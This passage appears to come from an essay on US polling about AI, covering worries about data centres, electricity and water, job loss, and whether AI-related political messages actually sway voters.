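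Some of the 35 per cent will have been thinking about extinction, and others about their children's homework or a data centre being built nearby. EconoTimes also covers a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports worries about electricity prices, power cuts and water, along with support for regulating data centres. A politician could reasonably conclude from these figures that voters who care about AI want cheaper electricity.

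Drawing on her experience running a progressive polling firm, Deiseroth (2026) writes in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* that generic messages about climate change "always test well" but bring politicians little benefit because voters have other priorities. The same could be true of any message about AI, including one that wins a MaxDiff test.

Talking about jobs at least connects AI to the economy, the issue voters rank highest. But most workers who hear a warning about jobs will probably still think of somebody else's. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.
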